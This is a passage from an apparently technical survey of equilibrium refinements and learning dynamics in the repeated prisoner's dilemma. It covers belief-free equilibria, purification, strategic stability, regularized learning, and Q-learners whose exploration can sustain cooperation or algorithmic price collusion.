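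Sugaya and Takahashi prove that this happens to every PPE that satisfies a regularity condition in two-player games with two public signals, either of which can follow any action. The main exceptions are equilibria in which it doesn't matter what the other player saw.

### Keeping the other player indifferent

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki constructed equilibria of this kind in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), published in 2002. In the simplest version, a player cooperates with probability x after the other cooperated and with a lower probability y after the other defected. In the running game, cooperating always costs 1, whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation is always worth 5. Cooperating now raises the chance of the other's cooperation in the next round by x − y, so a player is indifferent if

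5δ(x − y) = 1.

At δ = 0.8 the two probabilities must differ by 0.25, for example x = 0.95 and y = 0.70. Every sequence of actions is then a best reply, and each is worth 18.75 against a player about to cooperate with probability 0.95. Tit-for-tat at δ = 0.2 is the extreme case, with x = 1 and y = 0, which is why cooperating and defecting tied after every history.

Suppose that each player misperceives the other's action with probability e and doesn't know what the other perceived. The condition becomes 5δ(1 − 2e)(x − y) = 1, so at e = 0.05 the gap between x and y must grow to 0.28. The condition does not depend on a player's belief about what the other saw, which affects how much the player expects to earn but not which action is best. With x = 1, each player expects about 19.7, close to the 20 expected without errors.

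Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, turned this property into a general definition. A profile is a belief-free equilibrium if, after every pair of private histories, each player's continuation strategy is a best reply to the other's. It would still be a best reply if the player secretly learned everything the other had seen. In each round, each player therefore has a set of best actions that is the same after every history. This restores the simple one-step analysis that private signals otherwise rule out. Two-state machines can produce every payoff that such equilibria can reach with a given random device for choosing the sets of actions.

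In the prisoner's dilemma, patient players with accurate enough signals can reach every payoff that gives each of them more than permanent defection would. Ely and colleagues show that belief-free equilibria cannot reach all such payoffs in most other games. Where these equilibria exist, they can be very robust to noise in what players see. Sugaya and Takahashi prove that, for two sufficiently patient players, they survive even the borderline doubts that make the one-round punishment break down. This result requires each player's signals to meet a condition on how informative they are, and the equilibria's probabilities to leave room for small adjustments.

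### Small shocks to payoffs

An indifferent player has no reason to cooperate with 95 percent probability after one history and 70 percent after another. In 1973, Harsanyi addressed a similar problem in games played once. If each player in matching pennies has a small private preference for heads or tails that varies from game to game, the players follow their preferences but seem to an outsider to randomize. A mixed equilibrium is purifiable if it is the limit of such behavior as these preference shocks shrink to zero.

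Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied this test to Ely and Välimäki's equilibria in the case where players see past actions perfectly. They gave each player a fresh private payoff shock in every round and found that, for almost all distributions of the shocks, these equilibria are not limits of equilibria in which players remember only one round.

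The difficulty is easiest to see if player 2 reacts only to player 1's last action. Player 1's future then doesn't depend on what player 2 did in the previous round. Suppose the shock to player 1's payoff from cooperating is uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01. To cooperate with probability 0.95 after one action of player 2 and 0.70 after the other, player 1 must value cooperation 0.005 more in the first case. But player 1's future is the same in both cases, so player 1 uses the same cut-off and cooperates equally often. Player 2 then has nothing to gain from cooperating. This holds however small the shocks are, because a player who is otherwise indifferent will act on any shock.

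Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that if players can remember the whole past in the perturbed game, every equilibrium in which they always give both actions positive probability is purifiable. In the example, player 2 could make up the missing 0.005 by cooperating very slightly more or less often two rounds later, depending on player 2's own earlier action. Player 2 would also need a tiny incentive to do that, which would have to come from player 1's later behavior, and so on without end. The mixing is thus consistent with players who never randomize deliberately, but only if tiny effects of old actions persist forever. For people or firms with ordinary memories, the one-round result seems more relevant.

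Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, adds an evolutionary objection. Every strategy, including always defecting, earns 18.75 against the players who cooperate with probabilities 0.95 and 0.70. Against a player who always defects, however, the established strategy loses 3.75, while always defecting earns 0. Defectors therefore spread whatever their initial share. Heller proves that in the prisoner's dilemma, among other games, the only belief-free equilibria that withstand this kind of invasion are those that repeat stage-game equilibria.

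An experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and colleagues, cited by Heller, also counts against these equilibria as a description of behavior. The indifference condition requires milder retaliation when signals are more accurate, with a gap between x and y of 0.42 at an error rate of 20 percent and 0.28 at 5 percent. Contrary to this condition, the subjects retaliated more severely when signals were more accurate.

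### Perturbations and very patient players

Each of these tests changes one feature of the game. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a more demanding one in 1986, strategic stability, which applies to sets of equilibria. It perturbs the game by replacing each player's chosen strategy, with a small probability β, with another strategy that puts positive weight on everything the player could do. A set is stable if, for every such perturbation with small enough β, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the set, and if no smaller set has this property. Selten's trembling-hand perfection requires only that an equilibrium survive one sequence of vanishing mistakes.

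Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, applies the test to two players who care only about their long-run average payoffs. Always defecting is an equilibrium, but finite losses don't affect a long-run average, so cooperating once to see what happens doesn't lower a player's payoff.

The perturbation that exploits this uses a replacement strategy drawn once for the whole game. With a probability κ close to zero, the replacement chooses actions at random for ever. Otherwise it experiments: it cooperates for as long as both players have cooperated in every round, and then defects for ever. In the running game, these are the average payoffs from always defecting and from experimenting, when the other player intends always to defect:

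| The other player's actual strategy | Probability | Always defecting | Experimenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 − β | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment | β(1 − κ) | 0 | 4 |
| Act at random | βκ | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Experimenting is better by 4β(1 − κ), which is positive for every β above zero. The perturbed game therefore has no equilibrium close to perpetual defection, however small the perturbation.

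The replacement strategy for grim trigger follows the usual rules until a particular defection occurs, then starts to experiment. Every history has some chance of occurring in the perturbed game, so players sometimes reach the punishment state, where they are in the same position as two players who always defect. Grim trigger's margin in that state doesn't protect it, because the margin vanishes when measured in average payoffs.

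The result is weaker under discounting. The experimenting strategy amounts to grim trigger and, ignoring the random players, gives a higher payoff than defecting when β exceeds (1 − δ)/(4δ). This threshold is also always defect's invasion barrier against grim trigger, and it shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. Sufficiently patient players will therefore experiment for any given β, but for any given δ below 1, perpetual defection survives if β is small enough. Norman proves only the first kind of instability for discounted payoffs and says that the second doesn't hold.

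Win-stay, lose-shift fares better because players gain nothing by experimenting against it. Two players who use it soon return to mutual cooperation after any history. As the comparison of loops showed, neither endless defection nor cooperation with a player who keeps defecting averages as much as 4 against it. A strategy that does well against it even after mistakes must therefore also return to mutual cooperation. A profile "plays like" win-stay, lose-shift if, after every history, its actions differ from those of win-stay, lose-shift in only finitely many rounds. Norman's theorem states that the set of all mixtures of such profiles contains a stable set.

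The proof seems to need tighter conditions. In Norman's example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between 3 and 1 and averages the same as under cooperation. The step showing that a successful newcomer must return to cooperation then fails, although it holds with the payoffs of the running game. The set also seems too large, because two players who always cooperate "play like" win-stay, lose-shift after every history, and always defecting does better against them. In the running game, the case for win-stay, lose-shift rests on the comparison of loops rather than on the full theorem.

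Norman does not claim that stability selects efficient outcomes. An inefficient equilibrium could survive if it punished experiments after every history. Norman conjectures that such strategies could support any individually rational payoff, though they would have to be quite complicated.

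## What strictness predicts about players who learn

Few people work out an equilibrium before playing a repeated game. They try things and do more of what works. Theorists model this with rules that turn past payoffs into future behavior, and study where the players end up. Strictness affects the outcome, but its effect depends on whether players learn about whole strategies or single actions.

### Learning in a game played once

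A common standard for a learning rule is no regret, which means that over a long time no single fixed action would have earned the player more per round. This standard restricts only averages. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability Under Regularized Learning in Games*, adapt an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which two of the four actions always give a payoff 1/3 lower than the other two. Two players who coordinate on the inferior actions can still earn 2/3 a round, while no fixed action would have earned more than 1/2, so neither has any regret even though both use only actions that are never best.

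To learn more, one has to follow the players' behavior from round to round. Giannou and colleagues do this for a family of rules named "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a score for every action. After each round n the player adds to every score an estimate of what that action would have earned, multiplied by a learning rate γₙ. The player then chooses the probabilities x that maximize

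Σ xₐyₐ − h(x),

where yₐ is the score of action a and h is a penalty that keeps the player from committing to one action too early. One popular penalty gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its score, a rule known as exponential weights. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns 1 more, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and equal scores at the start bring the probability of cooperating down to 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7 percent, after 50 rounds.

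Some players can see what their other actions would have earned, such as drivers with a navigation app. Others see only the payoff of the action they chose. They can divide that payoff by the probability of choosing the action and add the result to that action's score alone. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, since a payoff of 5 from an action chosen with probability 1 percent counts as 500. These players need a learning rate that shrinks over time and a small amount of forced exploration that shrinks more slowly. In round 1,000, a typical learning rate is about 1 percent and a typical exploration rate is about 10 percent.

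An equilibrium is stable if players who start close to it probably stay close, and attracting if they probably converge to it. "Probably" here means that any probability below 1 is achievable if the players start close enough. A probability of 1 is not achievable because a run of unlucky estimates can always drive them away. Giannou and colleagues proved that, in almost all finite games, an equilibrium is both stable and attracting exactly when it is strict.

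The proof that strict equilibria attract players who learn tracks the players' distance from the equilibrium. For exponential weights, this distance is the logarithm of one over the probability of the equilibrium actions, which is zero at the equilibrium. Near a strict equilibrium, every other action earns strictly less, so each round reduces the distance on average. Randomness can raise or lower it, but because the learning rates shrink, the total effect of randomness over all future rounds is probably small. Players who start close enough therefore probably stay in the region where the distance falls on average. The learning rates also sum to infinity, so the average reductions are large enough in total to bring the distance to zero.

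The other half of the proof concerns mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, the two actions earn the same on average in equilibrium, but in any single round one wins 1 and the other loses 1. With exponential weights and a learning rate of 0.1, one round moves a player's probability of heads from 50 percent to either 55 or 45 percent, so the player can't stay within 1 percentage point of the equilibrium. This shows only that play can't stay within a single learning step of a mixed equilibrium, not how far it strays. Earlier work cited by Giannou and colleagues found that mixed equilibria don't attract play in an idealized version with continuous time and no noise either.

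The proof doesn't cover pure equilibria that aren't strict, such as "stay out, fight" in the entry game. These depend on ties that disappear if the payoffs change slightly, which is why the theorem excludes a negligible set of games. But games played over several moves have such ties built in.

The entry game shows what goes wrong at such a tie. Suppose both firms use exponential weights with very small learning rates and see what their other actions would have earned. The entrant starts by entering 10 percent of the time, and the incumbent by accommodating 10 percent of the time. Entry loses money, so the entrant gives it up. Meanwhile, the incumbent's probability of accommodating rises to 12.7 percent and stops there, because the incumbent learns nothing more once entry ends. Play stays near "stay out, fight" but doesn't return to it. If the entrant starts by entering half the time, the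 incumbent learns to accommodate before entry dies out, and the two end up at the strict equilibrium.

### Learning about whole strategies

A repeated game becomes a one-round game if each player picks a complete strategy at the start. None of the equilibria of this one-round game is strict, because a player can change what their strategy does off the equilibrium path without changing their payoff. As a result, no single profile reliably attracts learners who compare whole strategies.

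Boone and Mertikopoulos therefore look for sets of strategies. Take a set Cᵢ of pure strategies for each player, and consider all the mixtures that players can form from them. The sets are closed under better replies if a player always loses by switching to a strategy outside. With two players, this means that

uᵢ(a, c) < uᵢ(b, c)

for every outside strategy a, every strategy b in the player's own set and every strategy c in the opponent's set. An outsider has to do worse than even the worst member. The concept comes from Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull. A set with one strategy for each player is closed exactly when that pair is a strict equilibrium, and the set of all strategies is always closed because it has no outsiders.

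Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that, under exponential weights and similar learning rules, the set of all mixtures of a group of pure strategies is stable and attracting exactly when the group is closed under better replies. This holds even if the learning rate never shrinks, and with exponential weights the distance to the set then falls by a roughly constant factor per round. The theorem does not describe what players do inside the set, so it predicts nothing about matching pennies, where the smallest closed set is the whole game.

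In the payoff table for grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect at δ = 0.8, a closed set that contains grim trigger must also contain always cooperate, since both earn 20 against grim trigger. It must then also contain always defect, which earns 25 against always cooperate while the others earn 20. Always defect forms a closed set by itself, because against it grim trigger earns −1 and always cooperate −5, while always defect earns 0. It is therefore the only strict equilibrium of the three-strategy game and the only closed set smaller than the whole game.

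Learners can end up cooperating. Suppose two identical learners start with 20 percent probability on grim trigger, 79.9 percent on always cooperate and 0.1 percent on always defect. With very small learning rates and no noise, exponential weights follow the replicator equation. The probability of always defect therefore rises to about 4.5 percent and then falls toward zero, as its share does in an evolving population with this much grim trigger. The learners end with about 32 percent on grim trigger and 68 percent on always cooperate, and they cooperate in every round.

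The cooperative equilibria in this game form a continuous range, in which the strategy "always cooperate" has any probability up to 3/4. The theorem doesn't apply to this range, because the range includes only some of the mixtures of its two strategies. Boone and Mertikopoulos remark more generally that a connected range of equilibria cannot be stable and attracting unless its strategies form a closed set. This example suggests that their claim is too broad, at least without noise.

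The result for always defect also depends on which strategies the table includes. If it includes all 32 strategies of the two-round prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, every closed set contains an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium both players defect twice. Every closed set must therefore contain all eight strategies that tie with always defect. One of these cooperates in the second round if only the other player cooperated in the first. Against it, any strategy that starts by cooperating earns at least −1 + 0.8 × 4 = 2.2, while always defect earns 0, so the set must also contain all sixteen strategies that start by cooperating.

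The remaining eight strategies defect first and would cooperate after mutual defection. They must also be in the set, because they earn at least 8.2 against an opponent who cooperates first, cooperates again after being exploited, but defects after mutual cooperation, while a member that cooperates twice earns only 3.2. The only closed set therefore contains every strategy, so the theorem yields no prediction, even though the game has a unique SPE.

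### Learners who never find out

All this assumes that players learn something about every strategy. A player who sees only what happens learns nothing about histories that never occur, and can be wrong about them forever. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described the result as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct on the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere.

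In the entry game, suppose the entrant believes that the incumbent would fight, but the incumbent would actually accommodate. The entrant stays out, gets 0 and never sees any evidence against this belief. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would earn 1 by entering. It requires less than the empty threat, where the incumbent's strategy is to fight.

The same thing can happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always cooperate, each convinced the other is using grim trigger, earn 20 each at δ = 0.8. Each thinks permanent defection would earn 5, but it would actually earn 25. Michael Rothschild found a related problem in 1974 for a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product. The seller learns how profitable a price is only by charging it, so even a seller who experiments optimally may settle on the wrong price.

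Exploration helps only if it reaches the right histories. To find out how an opponent reacts to a defection, a player must defect and observe what follows, usually more than once. Players who learn what to do in each situation, instead of choosing a strategy for the whole game, can gather that evidence as they play.

### Learning state by state

Q-learning is the simplest and best-studied method of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, each player keeps a table with eight entries, one for each action in each of the four situations that the last round can produce. An entry estimates the discounted payoff from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. After each round, the player updates only the entry for the situation and action that just occurred:

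new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (payoff + δ × best entry in the next situation).

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The player usually takes the action with the higher entry, but with a small probability ε, called the exploration rate, picks an action at random.

The expression in the last bracket is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. When the table no longer changes on average, its entries solve that equation, given the other player's strategy. The margin in each situation is then the difference between its two entries. Two learners who use the same strategy can stay at such a point only if the strategy prescribes the action with the higher entry in all four situations, which makes every margin positive and the strategy a strict SPE. For example, two learners who always cooperate would switch at δ = 0.8, because their entry would be 20 for cooperating and 21 for defecting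 once. The strategies that remain are always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift, the three that pass the one-shot test over a range of discount factors.

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* raises the possibility that such a resting point is a weaker concept than an SPE, because an SPE has to hold after every history. For these strategies the two are equivalent, because every history leads to one of the four situations. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* proves the corresponding result for learners, that an equilibrium between learners with short memories is still an equilibrium when both can learn strategies with longer memories.

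A learner that rarely visits some situations may not learn the right Q-table. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* simulates a Q-learner against an opponent who always plays grim trigger. The payoffs are 6, 4, 1 and 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and the exploration rate is 1 percent. At δ = 0.2 the best reply is to defect from the start, but the learner ends up playing grim trigger.

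The learner's first defection ends cooperation for good, so the learner updates the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation only once. That entry starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards the payoff of 6, to about 1.2, although its true value is 6.25. The learner updates the entry for cooperating over many rounds, so that entry rises towards 5 and the table wrongly ranks cooperating above defecting. If the opponent instead makes a mistake in 1 percent of its moves, mutual cooperation occasionally resumes, the learner tries defection again, and it learns to defect in every situation.

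### Which equilibrium learners spend their time in

Two Q-learners that never stop exploring never settle permanently on one pair of strategies, because a run of unusual events can always reverse the order of two entries in a player's Q-table and so change that player's strategy. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore study what share of the time the players spend in each of the 256 possible pairs. They prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, the players keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture, and their simulations suggest, that the long-run shares don't depend on where the players start.

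Meylahn and Schäfer base their prediction on the theory of randomly disturbed systems. How long such a system stays in a resting state depends on how strong the disturbances are and how high a barrier they must overcome to dislodge it. Meylahn and Schäfer ignore differences in the strength of the disturbances because the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium. They measure the barrier by the smallest margin, since players are most likely to change strategy in the situation where the two entries are closest. Cooperation should then dominate when the smallest margin of win-stay, lose-shift exceeds that of always defect.

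Without exploration, the smallest margin is δ(R − P) − (T − R) for win-stay, lose-shift and P − S for always defect. The first is larger when δ exceeds (T − R + P − S)/(R − P), which is 0.5 with the running payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium from δ = 0.25, so for δ between 0.25 and 0.5, cooperation is possible but defection should prevail. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1.5, and since δ is below 1, cooperation should never dominate.

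Exploration weakens win-stay, lose-shift in two ways. The other player picks the unintended action with probability ε/2, so defecting changes whether the two actions match only with probability 1 − ε, net of these accidents. Mutual cooperation is also worth less, and the punishment is milder, if the other player sometimes does the opposite. In the running game the smallest margin becomes

δ(1 − ε)(4 − 5ε) − 1,

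while always defect keeps its margin of 1. For general payoffs, Meylahn and Schäfer derive the critical discount factor

δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

With the payoffs from the running example, the critical discount factor is 0.5 without exploration, 0.63 at ε = 0.1 and 0.83 at ε = 0.2. If ε is above about 0.26, it exceeds 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

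They compare only these two equilibria, because with exploration two grim-trigger players mostly defect. But the same calculation works for grim trigger, and gives these smallest margins at ε = 0.1:

| δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.36 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.68 |

Without exploration, grim trigger would have a smallest margin of 1 at all four discount factors, the same as always defect. Exploration lowers it because when one player cooperates during the punishment, the other may happen to cooperate in the same round, which restores cooperation. The more patient the players are, the more this small chance is worth. Grim trigger therefore never has the largest margin in the table, and it isn't an equilibrium when δ is above 0.89.

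To test the prediction, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination from ten starting tables for 200 million rounds. The discount factors ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, and the learning and exploration rates from 0.1 to 0.2. They scored the prediction with macro F1, which is 1 for a rule that sorts every case correctly and at most 0.5 for a rule that always gives the same answer.

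The formula's score depends on what counts as cooperation. It scores about 0.91 if cooperation means that players spend most of their time in the cooperative strategies among the five that the simulations track. It scores about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection occupies more than half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both players cooperate in more than half.

Part of the reason is that even two players who always use win-stay, lose-shift would both cooperate in only 82 percent of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67 percent at ε = 0.2. Playing other strategies some of the time can pull this below half. Near the critical value, there are also a fair number of rounds in which only one of them cooperates. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore treat the formula as a guide to where defection stops dominating, not to where full cooperation begins.

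A high score alone is modest evidence for the formula, because many of the combinations lie far from the critical value, where almost any sensible rule would sort them correctly. Moving the boundary in any direction lowers the score, which is stronger evidence because it shows that the formula puts the boundary in nearly the right place. Grim trigger is almost absent throughout the simulations, which fits its small margins, although the formula was not designed to predict this.

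The evidence is weaker for players who explore and learn slowly. With learning and exploration rates of 0.025, the score for cooperative strategies falls to 0.82. Meylahn and Schäfer attribute this to the time horizon. At low rates the ten starting tables can still lead to different results after 200 million rounds, so the players have not yet reached their long-run behavior. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which affects how much the entries fluctuate and so how often they cross a given margin.

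### What happens when exploration stops

Most simulations of pricing algorithms let the exploration rate fall to zero. The players then keep whatever strategy they have, whether or not it is an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* analyzes firms that experiment until a fixed deadline, choosing each price with a probability that rises with its entry. After the deadline, they always choose the price with the highest entry.

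A high price locks in for ever if two conditions hold for every firm at the deadline. First, the high price has the highest entry both in the firms' current situation and in the one that follows when everyone charges it. Second, in that later situation, no other price has an entry above the discounted profit from charging the high price for ever. These conditions concern only what the firms have learned, so the price can lock in even though undercutting may well be profitable, because firms that no longer try undercutting cannot learn that it is.

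The study then derives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in from a single path, on which all firms happen to charge the high price in every round of the experimental phase. In the running game, suppose two players' tables start at zero, with δ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, and the players choose actions with probabilities proportional to e raised to their entries. Suppose also that play starts in a situation other than mutual cooperation. In each of the first two rounds, both cooperate with probability 1/4, since both actions' entries are zero. The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation then rises to 2, 3.8 and 5.4 in successive rounds, and each rise makes a defection less likely. The chance that neither player ever defects is about 4.6 percent, even if the experimental phase lasts a thousand rounds.

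Players who follow this path end up cooperating forever without having punished anyone or learned what a defection would earn, which is self-confirming play, as the study notes. The argument works for any price with positive profits, including the competitive one, so lock-in is not evidence that a price is an equilibrium. The strategy behind it may be "naive collusion", in which firms charge the high price whatever the others did. This is a Nash equilibrium only if charging the high price is already a Nash equilibrium in a single round. Other tables lead to grim trigger. The two strategies produce identical behavior on the path of play, so they can be distinguished only by how the firms would respond to a price cut.

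### Learners without memory

Q-learners can also play without remembering the last round, storing one Q-value per action. They can't punish a defection because they can't condition on it, so cooperation between them is not an equilibrium. In simulations, they nonetheless often cooperate or charge high prices. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, explain why for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition.

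If nobody explores, two players at δ = 0.8 keep cooperating when their entries for cooperating are 20 and their entries for defecting are lower. But each time one player tries defection against a cooperator, its entry for defecting moves towards 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21. With a learning rate of 0.15, an entry that starts at 10 passes 20 after fifteen such trials, and the player switches to defecting.

The other extreme is a state in which both players defect, with table entries of 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating. A player who tries cooperation alone gets the expected −1 and learns nothing new. Cooperation looks better only if both players try it in the same round. When exploration is rare, this is far less likely than one player exploring alone. Xu and Zhao prove that, as the exploration rate goes to zero, the share of time the players spend in this state goes to 1, whatever their starting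 tables.

Getting there can take an extremely long time. In their simulations, the time grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. This happens because each update adds a share of the player's best entry to the payoff, so exploration can make a bad action look better. If a player's best entry is 15 and its entry for cooperating is 5, cooperating against a defector gives it −1 but moves the entry for cooperating towards −1 + 0.8 × 15 = 11. The entry rises despite the loss.

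Because of these inflated entries, the players keep returning to cooperation or high prices after undercutting each other. Each return lowers some of the entries, but further exploration raises them again, so progress towards the competitive outcome resembles a random walk. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one player from exploring unprofitable actions, the players reached the competitive outcome much sooner. Collusion without memory is therefore a long transition phase, but players with one round of memory can return to cooperation indefinitely, because under win-stay, lose-shift a defection lowers the defector's payoff.

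Xu and Zhao's result requires players to explore all actions at comparable rates. Under Boltzmann exploration, another common rule, players try an action less often the lower its entry is, so cooperators with very low entries for defecting hardly ever test it. Xu and Zhao exclude this rule and cite Arthur Dolgopolov's finding that, under some conditions, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive in the long run when players explore this way.
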